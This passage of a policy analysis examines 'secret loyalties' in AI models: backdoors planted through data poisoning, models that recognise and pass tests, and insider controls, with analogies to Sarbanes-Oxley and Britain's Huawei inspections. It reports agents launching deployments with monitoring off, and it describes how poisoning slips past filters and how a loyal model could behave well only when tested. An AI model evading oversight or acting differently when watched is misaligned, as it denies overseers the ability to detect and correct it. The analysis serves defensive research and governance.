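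A relying party can often narrow the search, because it knows who would gain from its decisions. The drone ministries could start with the bidders, swapping the manufacturers' names on otherwise identical bids and checking whether the model's choice changed. If the model preferred one name 55% of the time rather than 50%, about 800 comparisons would usually reveal it, which is practical for a handful of bidders. The ministries would still have to find out why the model had that preference, since it could come from praise for the manufacturer on the public web rather than from a secret loyalty. And if a loyalty appears only under a condition they did not think to include, they will find no preference.

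### Inspecting the training data

Auditors did far better when they could read the model's training data. Lamerton and Roger gave Claude Haiku 4.5 random samples of 100 training conversations and asked it to rate how concerning each one was, from 1 to 5. They did not tell it the principal, the condition, or that it was looking for a loyalty. When 12.5% of the training data was poisoned (used to instil the loyalty), five of the seven conversations with the highest rating were poisoned. At 6.25%, three of five were, and at about 3%, one of three.

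Black-box attempts on models trained on these three mixtures revealed almost nothing. Even when the auditor knew the principal, which is most of the answer, no more than one attempt in 150 succeeded. A small model reading 100 conversations without any guidance therefore did better than these auditors.

The figures measure how many of the flagged conversations were poisoned, not how many of the poisoned conversations the inspector caught. At the highest concentration, a sample of 100 conversations would contain about 12 poisoned ones, so fewer than half of them probably received the top rating. That may be enough for an investigator who needs only one good lead.

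The same success may not be possible with every secret loyalty. The poisoned conversations in this experiment encouraged political violence, which is easy to recognise as alarming. A few hundred examples that give slightly better reasons for buying one company's drones might look like ordinary advice. Banerjee and Aarne describe poisoning techniques that evade even a defender who knows exactly what the attack is meant to achieve, and they know of no method that reliably detects such data.

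The volume of data is a further problem, above all in pre-training. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a model trained on 100 trillion tokens, which are words or fragments of words. They assume that the number of poisoned documents an attacker needs does not grow with the model. They calculate that the attacker could then get past a filter that catches 99.9% of poisoned text by adding 287 million poisoned tokens, or 0.00029% of the data. A sample of 100 documents would almost certainly contain none of the poisoned text. Inspectors also depend on the company's records to know that the data they receive is the data the company used.

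### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Better tools might improve all these results, but in some cases mathematics limits what any tool can do. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) consider a bank that pays an outside company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The company returns a model that is accurate and looks normal, but keeps a secret key. With the key, it can alter a few details of any application, such as the last digits of the requested amount, so that the model approves it.

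Such a backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can distinguish the tampered model from an honestly trained one noticeably better than guessing. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem, a condition meant to exclude tests that would take impossibly long to run.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove two versions of this. One applies to any classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) when testers can only submit inputs and read outputs. It relies on digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a key can produce. The model behaves abnormally only when an input contains a valid signature, so a tester without the key would have to forge one to see anything wrong.

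The other version defeats testers who can also read all the weights and the training data. The attacker uses the prescribed training method and data, and tampers only with the random numbers that training starts from, so checking every training example would reveal nothing. However, the proof covers only two simple kinds of model, those based on a technique called random Fourier features and networks with a single hidden layer.

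Both versions depend on the assumption that no efficient method can solve certain mathematical problems. Cryptographers widely believe this, and some of the problems underlie modern encryption, but nobody has proved it.

Language models are much more complicated than the networks in the white-box proof, and they write text instead of choosing between two labels. The theorem therefore does not establish that someone could hide a backdoor in a frontier model from an auditor who has its weights. It does give good reason to doubt that any black-box test will ever catch every backdoor. Later researchers have built cryptographic backdoors directly into the weights of transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) classifies these as "unelicitable", which means that an auditor cannot find an input that sets the backdoor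 off. This is weaker than being undetectable, because an auditor might still notice something odd in the weights.

Kaneko also proves a limit on attackers who can influence the model only through the labels on poisoned examples, which show it how to respond to each input. The model has to learn the trigger rule from those examples, so a defender with equally many examples of inputs that do and don't set off the backdoor could run the same procedure and learn the same rule. If the rule is too hard for the defender to learn, it is also too hard for the model. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, attackers installed an easy rule with 86% to 94% accuracy and defenders recovered it with 85% to 93%. With a rule of cryptographic difficulty, neither did better than chance.

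An auditor who receives only the finished model has a harder task, since the result assumes that the defender already has representative examples of the trigger at work. Kaneko notes that in practice such examples come from deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour or from investigating an incident. In one experiment, an existing tool that searches a model's weights for likely triggers also produced good enough examples, but it became unreliable when the trigger combined more than eight pieces of text. Kaneko also gave the tool the exact response that the backdoor produced, which a real auditor might not know. The proof does not cover attackers who write to the weights directly or control the randomness in training. An insider who controls the training code might do both, while an outsider who plants documents on the web can do neither, so the proof gives less assurance against trusted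 insiders than against outsiders.

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) shows that a defender can remove a backdoor from certain models without finding it. Suppose a program adds numbers correctly except on a few inputs that an attacker has chosen. To compute x + y safely, the user picks a random number u, has the program compute x + u and y − u, and then has it add the two results. The program never receives x and y as a pair, so the attacker's chosen input is very unlikely to reach it. Repeating this with different random numbers and taking the most common answer makes an error even less likely.

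The method works for addition because the user can work out one sum from others. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove that it also works when the correct answers are close to certain simple mathematical functions. No known function of that kind gives the right answer to a question about drone bids, so the method remains unproven for language models.

A more general solution may be out of reach. In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) study a game in which the defender must judge whether a given input is the trigger. They prove that an efficient defence exists for any type of function that can be learned efficiently. But under a further cryptographic assumption, they prove that no efficient defence works for all functions that circuits of manageable size can compute. Particular kinds of model may still be defensible, but nobody has settled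 whether frontier language models are among them.

These theorems are about backdoors with triggers. A loyalty that is always active has to change the model's answers to ordinary questions, so enough well-chosen comparisons could in principle reveal it, provided the model doesn't detect the test.

### When a model recognises a test

A behavioural test shows how a model behaves during the test. This is good evidence of how it behaves in normal use only if the model cannot tell testing from normal use, or has no reason to behave differently. Volkswagen's engine software detected emissions tests and reduced the exhaust gases during them, so regulators' accurate measurements misled them about emissions on the road.

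A secretly loyal model has a reason to behave differently when tested, because discovery would end its usefulness to the principal. It doesn't need to be certain that it is being tested, since it could wait for a situation that auditors would find hard to imitate. When Petri had the activating condition but not the principal, Lamerton and Roger told it that their models needed evidence that the situation was real and that the user wasn't a researcher probing them. Petri still failed to trigger the loyalty.

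More testing of the same kind won't solve this, because a model that recognises the style of a test will also pass variations on it. Auditors can make their tests more realistic, for example by replaying documents from past procurements, and a government customer may be better placed to do this than the developer. They can also examine the weights or the training data, which the model cannot change by behaving well during the audit. But white-box tools that observe the model as it answers may miss a loyalty that stays inactive throughout.

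### What a clean result is worth

A short calculation shows how much a clean result should reassure a relying party. Suppose the party believes, before testing, that there is a 1% chance that a model has a secret loyalty. The test detects 30% of models that have one and wrongly flags 5% of models that don't. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody knows the true ones.

Among 10,000 such models, 100 are loyal and 9,900 are clean. The test passes 70 of the loyal models and 9,405 of the clean ones. Of the 9,475 models that pass, 70 are loyal, so passing the test lowers the probability that a model is loyal only from 1% to about 0.74%.

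In general, if p is the probability before the test, d the detection rate and f the rate of false alarms, the probability of a secret loyalty after a clean result is

p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)].

Keeping p at 1% and f at 5% gives the following results.

| Detection rate | Probability of a loyalty after a clean result |
|---|---|
| 5% | 1.00% |
| 30% | 0.74% |
| 50% | 0.53% |
| 90% | 0.11% |
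| 99% | 0.01% |

A clean result halves the probability of a secret loyalty only if the test catches about 53% of secretly loyal models, and reduces it tenfold only if the test catches about 91%. Eliminating false alarms would hardly help, because a test that catches 30% of secretly loyal models and never raises a false alarm would still leave a probability of 0.70%.

False alarms matter more when the test flags a model. In the example, it flags 30 loyal models and 495 clean ones, so a flagged model has only a 5.7% chance of being loyal, which is enough to justify a closer look but hardly enough to support an accusation.

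Passing ten independent tests like this one would reduce the probability of a secret loyalty to about 0.05%, although 40% of clean models would fail at least one. But the tests would not be independent if a loyal model passed each of them for the same reason, for example because none of them contained its trigger. A test is also weaker if loyal models can recognise it. If they did so 80% of the time and then behaved well, the detection rate would fall from 30% to 6%, and a clean result would lower the probability from 1% to only 0.99%.

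Anyone relying on a test should judge it by its detection rate for the attack they fear. A test might catch 90% of clumsy loyalties but almost none of those designed by someone who has studied the test. A junior engineer may know part of the company's test suite, but a chief executive can ask to see all of it, so a clean result should reassure a customer less about the chief executive than about the engineer.

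### What tests add to evidence about training

Even weak tests are worth running. They make it risky to build a loyalty that shows itself often, which pushes an attacker towards narrower loyalties that do less for the principal. They can also catch tampering that involved no employee, such as poisoned web pages that the company collected unknowingly. Outsiders can run black-box tests without relying on the company's account of itself, as long as the company gives them the same model its customers use.

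Evidence about how a company made a model can lower the probability of a secret loyalty before anyone tests the model. Suppose reliable records rule out nine-tenths of the ways someone could have tampered, and so reduce the initial probability from 1% to 0.1%. The weak test then lowers it further, to about 0.07%. In this example the records lower the probability far more than the test does, and their effect remains even if the model recognises every test.

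Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues suggest verifying the training instead of searching for the backdoor afterwards. A developer could prove mathematically that it had followed an agreed training procedure, using random numbers that it had not chosen alone. This would require considerably more computation than the training itself. It also works only if the customer can specify the procedure in advance and needs the developer just to carry it out. A frontier company's customers cannot do that, because they are paying for its judgement about which data to use and which answers to reward. A proof that the company had followed its own procedure would not show that the people who designed the procedure were honest.

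## Which internal controls stop an insider?

Records of how a company made a model are good evidence only if an insider could not have falsified or avoided them. That depends on the company's internal controls, the rules and mechanisms that prevent unauthorised changes to a model or reveal them afterwards. Good controls can stop an employee who acts alone and make tampering much harder for a small group. They stop a chief executive only if the chief executive cannot waive them, which is harder to arrange.

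### From hiring to release

In the earlier example of a model that ministries use to compare bids for drones, an engineer on the post-training team might take a bribe to make it favour one manufacturer. The company's first defence is vetting, which means checking people's backgrounds before hiring them and watching for warning signs afterwards. Vetting can catch applicants with false identities, whom Anthropic says it has encountered. It is much weaker against someone who joined honestly and took a bribe two years later, and it hardly applies to a chief executive who founded the company.

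Under a rule of least privilege, the company gives each person only the access that their current task requires, and withdraws it when the task ends. This prevents a chip specialist from editing the post-training data, but not the bribed engineer, whose job is to edit it. It still reduces the number of people who could tamper with the data, and the number of suspects if somebody does.

Banerjee and Aarne recommend recording where each piece of training data came from. For a web page, this means the address and the time of collection, and for synthetic data, which AI models write, it means the model that wrote each sample. The origin of synthetic data matters because of an effect called subliminal learning. If a model with some trait writes text unrelated to the trait, another model built from the same base model can acquire the trait by training on that text. A person reading the text would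 find nothing wrong with it, so the record of its origin may be the only clue.

The company can keep approved data on drives that nobody can overwrite, and log every later edit or filter as a separate step. It can also plant known malicious samples to test whether its filters catch them. If they don't, somebody may have weakened or replaced a filter. These measures obstruct an employee who wants to slip examples into a dataset after its approval. They do little against a poisoned web page, because the record of where it came from would be accurate, and nothing against malicious examples that a manager has approved.

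The engineer would therefore have to propose the slanted examples openly. The company can then use multi-party authorisation, which requires at least one other person to approve a sensitive change. This requirement should cover the data, the training code, the reward signal and the model's written rules, which Anthropic calls a constitution. Changing a sentence in those rules could affect much of the training that follows. Software has to enforce the requirement, because someone could otherwise bypass it, as xAI said happened to its review process for Grok's system prompt in May 2025.

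A second approver can stop an engineer's change only if they understand it well enough to object, and a few hundred slightly slanted examples of procurement advice might look reasonable. Requiring a second approver also doesn't stop two employees who collude, or a chief executive who asks two obedient subordinates to propose and approve the change.

During training, the company can keep a tamper-evident log of who did what. In a common design, each entry includes a hash of the entry before it, which is a checksum that is very hard to forge. If someone alters an old entry, the hashes no longer match. An administrator who controls the whole log could recompute all the later hashes to hide the change, so the company can regularly send the latest hash to someone the administrator doesn't control. If that person reports to the chief executive, the log is good evidence against engineers, and if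 they work outside the company, it is also evidence that the chief executive hasn't rewritten it. The log can't show that an entry was true when someone made it, or reveal an action that the system never recorded.

Banerjee and Aarne would like companies to save the weights at every training step, together with the data, settings and random numbers that produced them. An investigator could then repeat part of the training and compare the results. But this would take an enormous amount of storage, and repeating the training does not currently reproduce exactly the same weights. Crude edits directly to the weights are easier to find because the model's prediction errors suddenly increase, but training on poisoned data does not necessarily cause such a jump.

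When testing ends, the company can compute a hash of the finished weights, and the people who approve the release can sign it to show that they approved exactly those weights. The company's servers can refuse to load weights without the required signatures, and the company can keep checking that the weights in use match the approved hash. This stops an administrator from replacing the tested model, unless the administrator also controls the signing keys or the software that checks the signatures. It doesn't protect against the drone examples, because the engineer added them before anyone signed. The system prompt needs similar protection because a malicious prompt could contain the trigger for a backdoor, as Banerjee and Aarne point out.

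Finally, someone outside the team that built the model can confirm that the tests took place, the necessary approvals exist and the released weights are the tested ones. This independent sign-off can stop a small group that controls the training, provided the signer can inspect the original records and doesn't belong to the group. It can stop a chief executive only if the chief executive cannot overrule or dismiss the signer.

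### How much a second approver helps

Suppose 200 people can each change a model alone, and each independently has a 0.5% chance of being willing to tamper with it, for their own reasons or for someone else. The rate is illustrative, because nobody knows the true one. The probability that at least one of the 200 is willing to tamper is then 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63%.

If two people must agree to a change, and whoever proposes it may choose the other, tampering requires two compromised people who find each other. The probability that exactly one of the 200 is compromised is 200 × 0.005 × 0.995¹⁹⁹, or about 37%. The probability that none is compromised is also about 37%, which leaves a 26% chance that at least two are.

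The result is much better if the company assigns the reviewer at random and honest reviewers always catch the change. A compromised person then succeeds only if the reviewer is also compromised. If every compromised person makes one attempt, the total chance of success is about 200 × 0.005 × 0.005, or 0.5%. The table compares this with a company that has reduced the number of people with access to 20.

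| Rule | 200 people | 20 people |
|---|---|---|
| **One person can make a change alone** | 63% | 9.5% |
| **Two must agree and may choose each other** | 26% | 0.4% |
| **The company assigns the reviewer at random** | 0.5% | 0.05% |

The first two rows give the chance that the company employs people who could tamper successfully, while the last gives the chance that an attempt succeeds. Limiting access to 20 people who choose their own reviewers gives about as much protection as allowing 200 people access and assigning their reviewers at random. A company can both limit access and assign reviewers at random.

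These figures depend on generous assumptions. People's chances of being compromised are not independent if a foreign state recruits two friends, or if a manager hires people who share a grievance. Honest reviewers also miss some harmful changes. If they miss one in ten, the 0.5% in the table rises to about 10%, because nearly all reviewers are honest and their mistakes let through far more than the few dishonest reviewers do. Repeated attempts raise the chance of success too. If honest reviewers catch every harmful change but treat each one as an innocent mistake, and every compromised person tries ten times, the chance of success is about 4%.

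An executive override can undo most of the benefit of review. If five executives can approve a change without review, and each has a 0.5% chance of being compromised and using that power, the total chance of tampering rises from 0.5% to about 3%. A single executive with a 5% chance would raise it to about 5.5%. Better reviewers cannot bring the total below the chance that someone with an override misuses it. An executive who can choose the reviewers, or dismiss one who refuses to approve a change, has much the same power without a formal override.

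### What developers say they do

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) describes several of these controls. A second employee must approve requests for access to model weights and other sensitive resources. Staff computers run only approved software, and people with privileged access to the company's cloud systems must log in again every hour. Most of these controls are meant to prevent theft. An AI monitor is more relevant to tampering. It compares the stated purpose of a code change with what the change does, but it mainly covers infrastructure code, because researchers put their code into the shared codebase less consistently.

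These protections are part of ASL-3, a security standard that does not aim to stop "sophisticated insiders". Anthropic uses this term for anyone, whatever their skill, who has persistent access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access to them. That presumably includes many of the people who train the models and any executive who can ask for access. Read broadly, it might also include some staff at the cloud companies that run Claude on their own machines. Anthropic acknowledges that defending against such people would require more investment in security than it had made.

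Anthropic's separate report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work also leaves out threats from deliberate harmful actions by people. Anthropic does have controls on its most trusted staff, who need a second approval like everyone else. But a standard that excludes those staff gives little assurance to a customer who fears them.

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* sets out what the company plans to do next. The table separates what Anthropic says it already does from what it has promised. The first row dates from February, and the other rows are as of 19 October 2026.

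| Measure | Status, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|
| **A second employee approves access to weights** | In use |
| **Signatures on all internal token traffic, the text that passes to and from models** | In use |
| **A check that outputs come from a specific set of weights** | Prototype |
| **Central records of all critical development work, which AI searches for suspicious behaviour by people or agents** | Due 1 January 2027 |
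| **A "strong majority" of a list of security improvements** | Due 1 July 2027 |
| **A check of sampled post-training data and rewards against the constitution** | No longer routine |

The prototype addresses the risk that someone changes or replaces a model after training. Anthropic's *Previous goals*, an archive of completed and abandoned plans, mentions attackers who might do this to make a model serve their own ends. The prototype's signatures have exposed one rare and harmless fault, which is some evidence that they can detect a discrepancy in a working system.

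The central records would do more against the bribed engineer. Anthropic calls this goal "eyes on everything", and one stated purpose is to ensure that insiders, attackers or AI models have not manipulated training. However, in the heading Anthropic promises only to move towards this goal. Anthropic also notes that security depends on the weakest link, but it could meet its July target without finishing all the listed improvements, and an insider may need only one gap.

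Anthropic stopped its routine check of training data against the constitution because the check had found nothing that existing reviews had missed. A later repeat on another sample also found nothing. Stopping the check is a reasonable way to save effort if the aim is to find accidental conflicts. But even a check that almost never finds anything may deter insiders, and it no longer deters those who know it has stopped. The check was designed to find only egregious conflicts that Claude could recognise, so it would probably have missed the drone examples.

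All of this is Anthropic's own account. The company has been fairly candid about its progress, disclosing that it postponed one project from May to September and that the project had largely neglected physical security. But a relying party should treat even the measures "in use" as reported rather than verified.

OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's publications on monitoring mostly concern AI agents. Pistillo and colleagues write that OpenAI reports monitoring its frontier models in "most" deployment settings, and they cite Google DeepMind's June 2026 plan for controlling agents as evidence that automated monitors now do most of the reviewing. Such monitoring might catch an employee who asks an agent to poison a dataset, but it would miss one who edits the data by hand. It also may not flag a change that an executive has approved.

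### Do the rules bind executives?

Senior executives and technical leads at frontier companies can access the training infrastructure directly, bypass security and use helpful-only models, according to *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*. Helpful-only models are versions trained without refusals, which companies usually keep for internal use. They have legitimate uses, such as testing what a criminal could do with a model. But they would also write a thousand subtly slanted training examples without refusing, work for which a tamperer might otherwise need a human accomplice. A company that restricts changes to its training data but lets executives use such a model unrecorded still gives those executives a tool for preparing tampered data.

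In *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, a summary of their paper, Kwon and colleagues say they want developers to adopt "zero-trust governance for pipeline access, including for executives". Zero trust is a network security principle under which a system checks every user and device each time, regardless of their position or location. For a chief executive, it would mean no standing access to weights or training data, a second approval for every request, and a log that goes to someone who doesn't report to the chief executive.

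Software can enforce the second approval, but it can't make the approver independent, because an engineer who receives a request from the chief executive knows that the chief executive decides on promotions. Assigning the approver at random helps a little, because the chief executive can't pick the most compliant person. Automatically sending every refusal to someone outside management would help more, because the chief executive couldn't then simply ask another engineer.

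Executives can reasonably worry that needing approval would slow them down in an emergency. A company could let one executive halt a training run or withdraw a model alone, while still requiring other people's approval to change or release a model. Most emergencies call for stopping something, such as a training run that has gone wrong or a model that is helping criminals, so this preserves the most important emergency power without giving anyone a way to insert a loyalty. Some urgent repairs do require changing the model, and for those the company could allow a temporary fix that expires unless independent reviewers approve it.

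A developer could also train its models to refuse to help anyone, including its own leaders, seize power illegitimately. In Davidson and colleagues' scenario, a leader orders an obedient AI system to make the next model disloyal. If the system refused, the leader would at least have to find another way.

The leader could also get around a model's refusal by using a helpful-only model, which has no refusals, or by ordering staff to train the refusal out. The leader could instead disguise the request, since "improve the model's advice on procurement" gives an AI engineer no more reason to refuse than a human one. A model that is already secretly loyal might refuse everyone except its principal. A model that refused to help train any disloyal model would also hinder defenders, because researchers such as Lamerton and Roger deliberately train such models to study how to detect them.

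A model's refusal is only as reliable as the controls on its training and on the written rules behind it. Outsiders can read Anthropic's constitution, but when the company deploys a model trained on a new version, it allows itself up to 90 days to update the public one. It may also train on unpublished guidelines, provided they are consistent with the constitution. Training a model to refuse is probably still worthwhile, because a leader who wanted to get around a refusal would have to change the model or gain access to a different one, and under good controls either step would leave a record.

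### When AI agents do the work

Most of these controls depend on one person noticing what another has done. At frontier companies, AI agents now do much of the work, and people look at very little of it. Pistillo and colleagues estimate that humans give a dedicated safety review to less than 0.01% of the agents' activity.

The estimates of how much agent work people review come from the companies' own figures. Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts of agents' work a week, or one or two in every thousand, which implies a weekly total of 50 to 100 million. People read about 50 of that total, or between 0.00005% and 0.0001%. OpenAI's figures imply that between 0.001% and 0.01% of its coding agents' work reached human reviewers. The Anthropic estimate covers only its most-used internal platform. Neither estimate includes ordinary code review, in which employees read what an agent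 has written before accepting it.

In February, Anthropic reported about 10,000 flags a week, with one researcher reading about 20 full transcripts as well as AI-written summaries. If the figures are comparable, the share of flagged transcripts that people read in full fell from about one in 500 to one in 2,000 within the year. Some of the increase in flags may reflect wider monitoring.

A low rate of human review would matter less if the monitors reliably picked out the right transcripts. In a pilot test, the monitor Anthropic used in February caught 91% of 187 simulated attacks. But the companies have published no comparable test of the people who read the flagged transcripts. Anthropic did not extensively evaluate its human review, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for its reviewers as future work. Pistillo and colleagues suggest planting deliberate flaws, such as a code change with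 a backdoor, and counting how many get past both the monitors and the people. US airport security already does something similar by projecting images of fictitious weapons onto screeners' X-ray displays.

Ordinary review can also fail. Anthropic found that employees approving agents' commands could be fooled by even a simple attempt to make a harmful command look relevant. It says people stop paying attention because nearly all commands are harmless. Most users also let the agent make code changes and run simple commands without asking. In a trial that Pistillo and colleagues describe, people whose AI agent had covert instructions to favour one option chose that option 86% of the time.

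Agents also make a second approver less effective as a safeguard. In the earlier example, random assignment worked because a dishonest engineer would almost certainly draw an honest reviewer. But if the same secretly loyal model writes and reviews a change, the reviewer is as disloyal as the author, even if the review is assigned at random among a thousand copies of the model. A separate monitor may be vulnerable too, because someone who can alter the training pipeline may also be able to alter the monitor. Kwon and colleagues cite research in which 32 poisoned examples were enough to put a backdoor into a classifier that screens text for harmful content. They suggest that defenders may need monitoring tools from an independent source.

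People may also react too slowly. In one incident at OpenAI, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, but it took two and a half hours to stop the run. A large incident would take longer to deal with. Pistillo and colleagues give the example of 5,000 flags, which people would need nearly two years to clear at 50 a week, though a company could presumably speed up in an emergency. Agents can also interfere with the monitoring. OpenAI's agents have launched new deployments with it turned off.

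Agents do have one security advantage over human employees, because they leave a detailed record of their work. An AI monitor can read all of it, whereas no manager could read everything an engineer thinks and says. If a company can establish that the monitor is honest, it might eventually supervise agents more closely than it ever supervised people. But the company would have to protect the monitor's training as carefully as the training of the model it watches.

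### The cost in research speed

Banerjee and Aarne acknowledge that many of their recommended measures slow people down, and think this is why companies don't adopt them. Human review takes up a larger share of a project's time as agents get faster. Suppose a project needs 100 hours of work and five hours of review. If agents cut the work to ten hours and review still takes five, review rises from about 5% of the total time to a third. According to Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic has reported that around 80% of the time in Claude's work sessions is spent waiting for a person. A company racing its competitors therefore has a growing incentive to remove human review, which many of these controls depend on.

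Some controls take much less work than others. Hashes, signatures and logs run automatically once engineers have built them. Dividing knowledge among separate teams takes a lot of work, and Banerjee and Aarne warn that it could also make the data filters worse. Anthropic has built small test environments to measure how much extreme security would slow its work. In May 2026 it doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. By October it planned to run some models in isolated environments soon, which suggests that at least part of the burden was smaller than it had feared.

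A company could keep most of its speed by requiring few human approvals for routine experiments, as long as nothing from them can enter a released model without review. Randomly assigned reviewers would then carefully examine the final post-training data, the rewards, the written rules and any change to the filters or monitors. This might delay a release by days or weeks. That seems reasonable for a model that may serve millions of people for months, though a company whose rivals skip the same checks will find the delay harder to accept.

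## Why does outside trust come after internal controls?

If a company cannot rule out tampering by its own staff, it cannot credibly rule it out to anyone else. No published work appears to argue for this order in full, but research on AI integrity and Britain's inspections of Huawei's telecoms equipment supply the parts of an argument:

1. The claim that nobody tampered with a model includes the claim that no employee did.
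2. To establish that no employee did, someone needs a complete record of the changes to the model, proof of who made each change, and proof that the model they examine is the one in use.
3. Only the company's internal controls can produce this evidence.
4. A company without such controls therefore cannot establish that no employee tampered with its model.
5. So it cannot establish for customers, regulators or anyone else that nobody did.

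"Nobody" includes employees, so any dispute has to be about the evidence. The argument holds for the tools auditors have now, but it could fail if researchers invented a test of finished models that caught nearly every secret loyalty.

Without such a test, outsiders need each piece of this evidence. If the record is incomplete, the tampering may be in the missing part. If the company cannot prove who made a change, one person may have approved their own work under a second name. If the model in use differs from the model under examination, the rest of the evidence is about the wrong model. Even all of this evidence isn't enough, because a reviewer may have approved slanted training examples without seeing what was wrong with them.

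Outsiders also can't produce the evidence afterwards because, as Banerjee and Aarne note, poisoned data leaves no obvious trace in the finished model. If nobody recorded the data when the company used it, a later investigator has little to recover. An outside body could in principle run the recording system, but it would still be an internal control because it has to operate inside the training pipeline.

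### Evidence that satisfies only the chief executive

Suppose a company has good controls, and its chief executive has justified confidence that no employee tampered with the model. This is the first stage of assurance. A customer who saw the same records would still have less assurance, because the chief executive knows whether they ordered any tampering themselves, and the customer can't check that.

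A chief executive who did order it could undermine each piece of evidence by moving the work to computers the log doesn't cover, using obedient subordinates as approvers, or giving auditors a different model from the one customers use.

An honest chief executive needs to worry only about tampering by employees, while a customer also needs to worry about tampering by the chief executive. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 5% chance that an employee has tampered with a model and, independently, a 2% chance that the chief executive has. Internal controls could reduce the first risk to 0.1%, and checks that the chief executive cannot override could reduce the second to 0.1%.

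| Safeguards | Chance of tampering, as an honest chief executive sees it | Chance of tampering, as a customer sees it |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 5% | 6.9% |
| **Checks on the chief executive only** | 5% | 5.1% |
| **Controls on employees only** | 0.1% | 2.1% |
| **Both** | 0.1% | 0.2% |

Checks on the chief executive do little for the customer while any employee could still have tampered with the model. Controls on employees help the customer more, but the customer's estimate of the remaining risk should still be 21 times as large as the chief executive's. This assumes the customer has good reason to believe that the controls work. If it has only the company's word, its estimate should be closer to 6.9%.

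Davidson and colleagues recommend that security against secret loyalties hold against senior executives as well as staff. They concede that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards on the way to seizing power. But they think no leader acting alone could remove certain safeguards, such as government oversight or terms of service enforced by software. The second stage, in which outsiders are confident that the leadership hasn't tampered either, requires at least some evidence from safeguards that no leader can remove alone.

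### Company accounts under Sarbanes-Oxley

Investors have a similar problem with company accounts, because the managers who prepare them may falsify them. After executives at Enron and WorldCom did this on a huge scale, the US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Section 404(a) requires a public company's management to assess every year whether its internal controls over financial reporting are effective. Section 404(b) requires an outside auditor to attest to that assessment.

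Securities and Exchange Commission rules bar management from calling the controls effective if it knows of a material weakness, a flaw that leaves a reasonable possibility that the company will fail to prevent a significant error in its accounts or detect it in time. Since 2007, the audit regulator has required auditors to give their own opinion on the controls, but not a separate one on management's assessment. Auditors therefore have to examine the controls directly and can't simply check that management followed a sensible procedure in assessing them.

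The law fits the argument fairly well. The company has to build and examine the controls, and the auditor gives an opinion on those same controls. A company with no working controls could still hire an auditor, but the auditor would have to report that the controls were ineffective. The law also reflects the fact that management's assessment isn't enough for investors who may have reason to fear management.

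It gives much less support to the idea that the first stage should come earlier in time. Large companies had to start complying with both subsections in the same financial year, the first one ending on or after 15 November 2004. Smaller companies started three years later, with management's assessment alone. Regulators repeatedly postponed the outside attestation for them, largely because of its cost, and in 2010 Congress permanently exempted them from it, so their investors still have only the first stage. An AI company that promises to invite outside scrutiny once its own controls are ready could easily end up with only the first stage too.

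AI auditors have hardly any evidence beyond the company's own records, whereas financial auditors have several sources. A financial auditor can ask a bank to confirm a balance, ask customers what they owe and count the goods in a warehouse, so auditors can sometimes approve a company's accounts even though they judge its controls ineffective. In AI, a cloud provider that rents computers to the company could confirm how much computing the company used and when. This might expose a training run missing from the log, but it wouldn't show what the training data taught the model. Outside assurance therefore probably depends more on internal controls in AI than in accounting.

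Financial auditors can ignore small errors, because investors don't mind if a large company's profits are wrong by a few thousand dollars. They test samples and aim for reasonable assurance that the accounts contain no significant errors. An AI auditor can't assume that a small change is harmless, since a few hundred training examples out of many millions might be enough to give a model a secret loyalty. Accountants also have detailed rules for what a correct entry looks like, and AI companies have nothing comparable for training examples.

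### Huawei's equipment in British networks

Britain's decade of inspecting Huawei's products was closer to an AI audit. Huawei, a Chinese company, supplied equipment for British telecoms networks, and the government was concerned about the risks of relying on it. In November 2010, under an agreement with the government, the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened. Huawei owned the centre, but its staff of about 40 needed the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services. They looked for weaknesses in Huawei's products and reported them to the network operators and to what is now the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ. From 2014, an oversight board led by a senior GCHQ official advised the government each year on whether the arrangement was working.

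The centre's staff could read Huawei's source code, the text that programmers write. But the equipment runs a binary, a file of machine instructions built from that code. Reading the source code is useful only if the installed binary was built from it. Otherwise, as Tom's Hardware's *UK Report* explains, Huawei could have shown the reviewers a clean version and put a backdoor in the equipment. To guard against this, reviewers can build a binary from the code they read and check that it is equivalent to the installed one. The NCSC wanted the centre to be able to do this routinely for products in British networks, according to Capacity Media's *UK security report identifies Huawei shortcomings in network systems*.

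The centre first tried to match a binary in 2011. It failed because a team at Huawei's headquarters had been extracting and sending only the source code for features British operators had bought. In December 2016 Huawei promised to provide all the code and its build environments. The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2020* records one verified product by 2018 and eight product builds by the end of 2019. But Huawei was still matching binaries as a special project, and its normal build process did not reliably produce matching ones. The NCSC therefore doubted the improvement would last.

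The NCSC also expected Huawei to be able to trace every binary to its source code and to the people who wrote that code. The centre found poor management of source code and build environments in 2016 and again in 2018. The NCSC concluded that Huawei could not deliver "end-to-end integrity in its products", and had limited confidence that the company could find the root causes of its faults. Huawei thus had trouble producing all the evidence that the argument requires: a record of changes, proof of who made them and proof that the recorded code matches the product in use. The centre had government backing, vetted staff and access to source code, but it couldn't supply evidence that Huawei's own processes had failed to produce.

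### How far the Huawei case supports the argument

The board's confidence fell over these years, only partly because it could not match binaries. The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2016 Annual Report* advised that the risks to national security had been sufficiently mitigated. By 2018 the board could give "only limited assurance", according to Computing's *Government report warns of security risks posed by Huawei hardware*. The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019* repeated this judgement and found no material progress.

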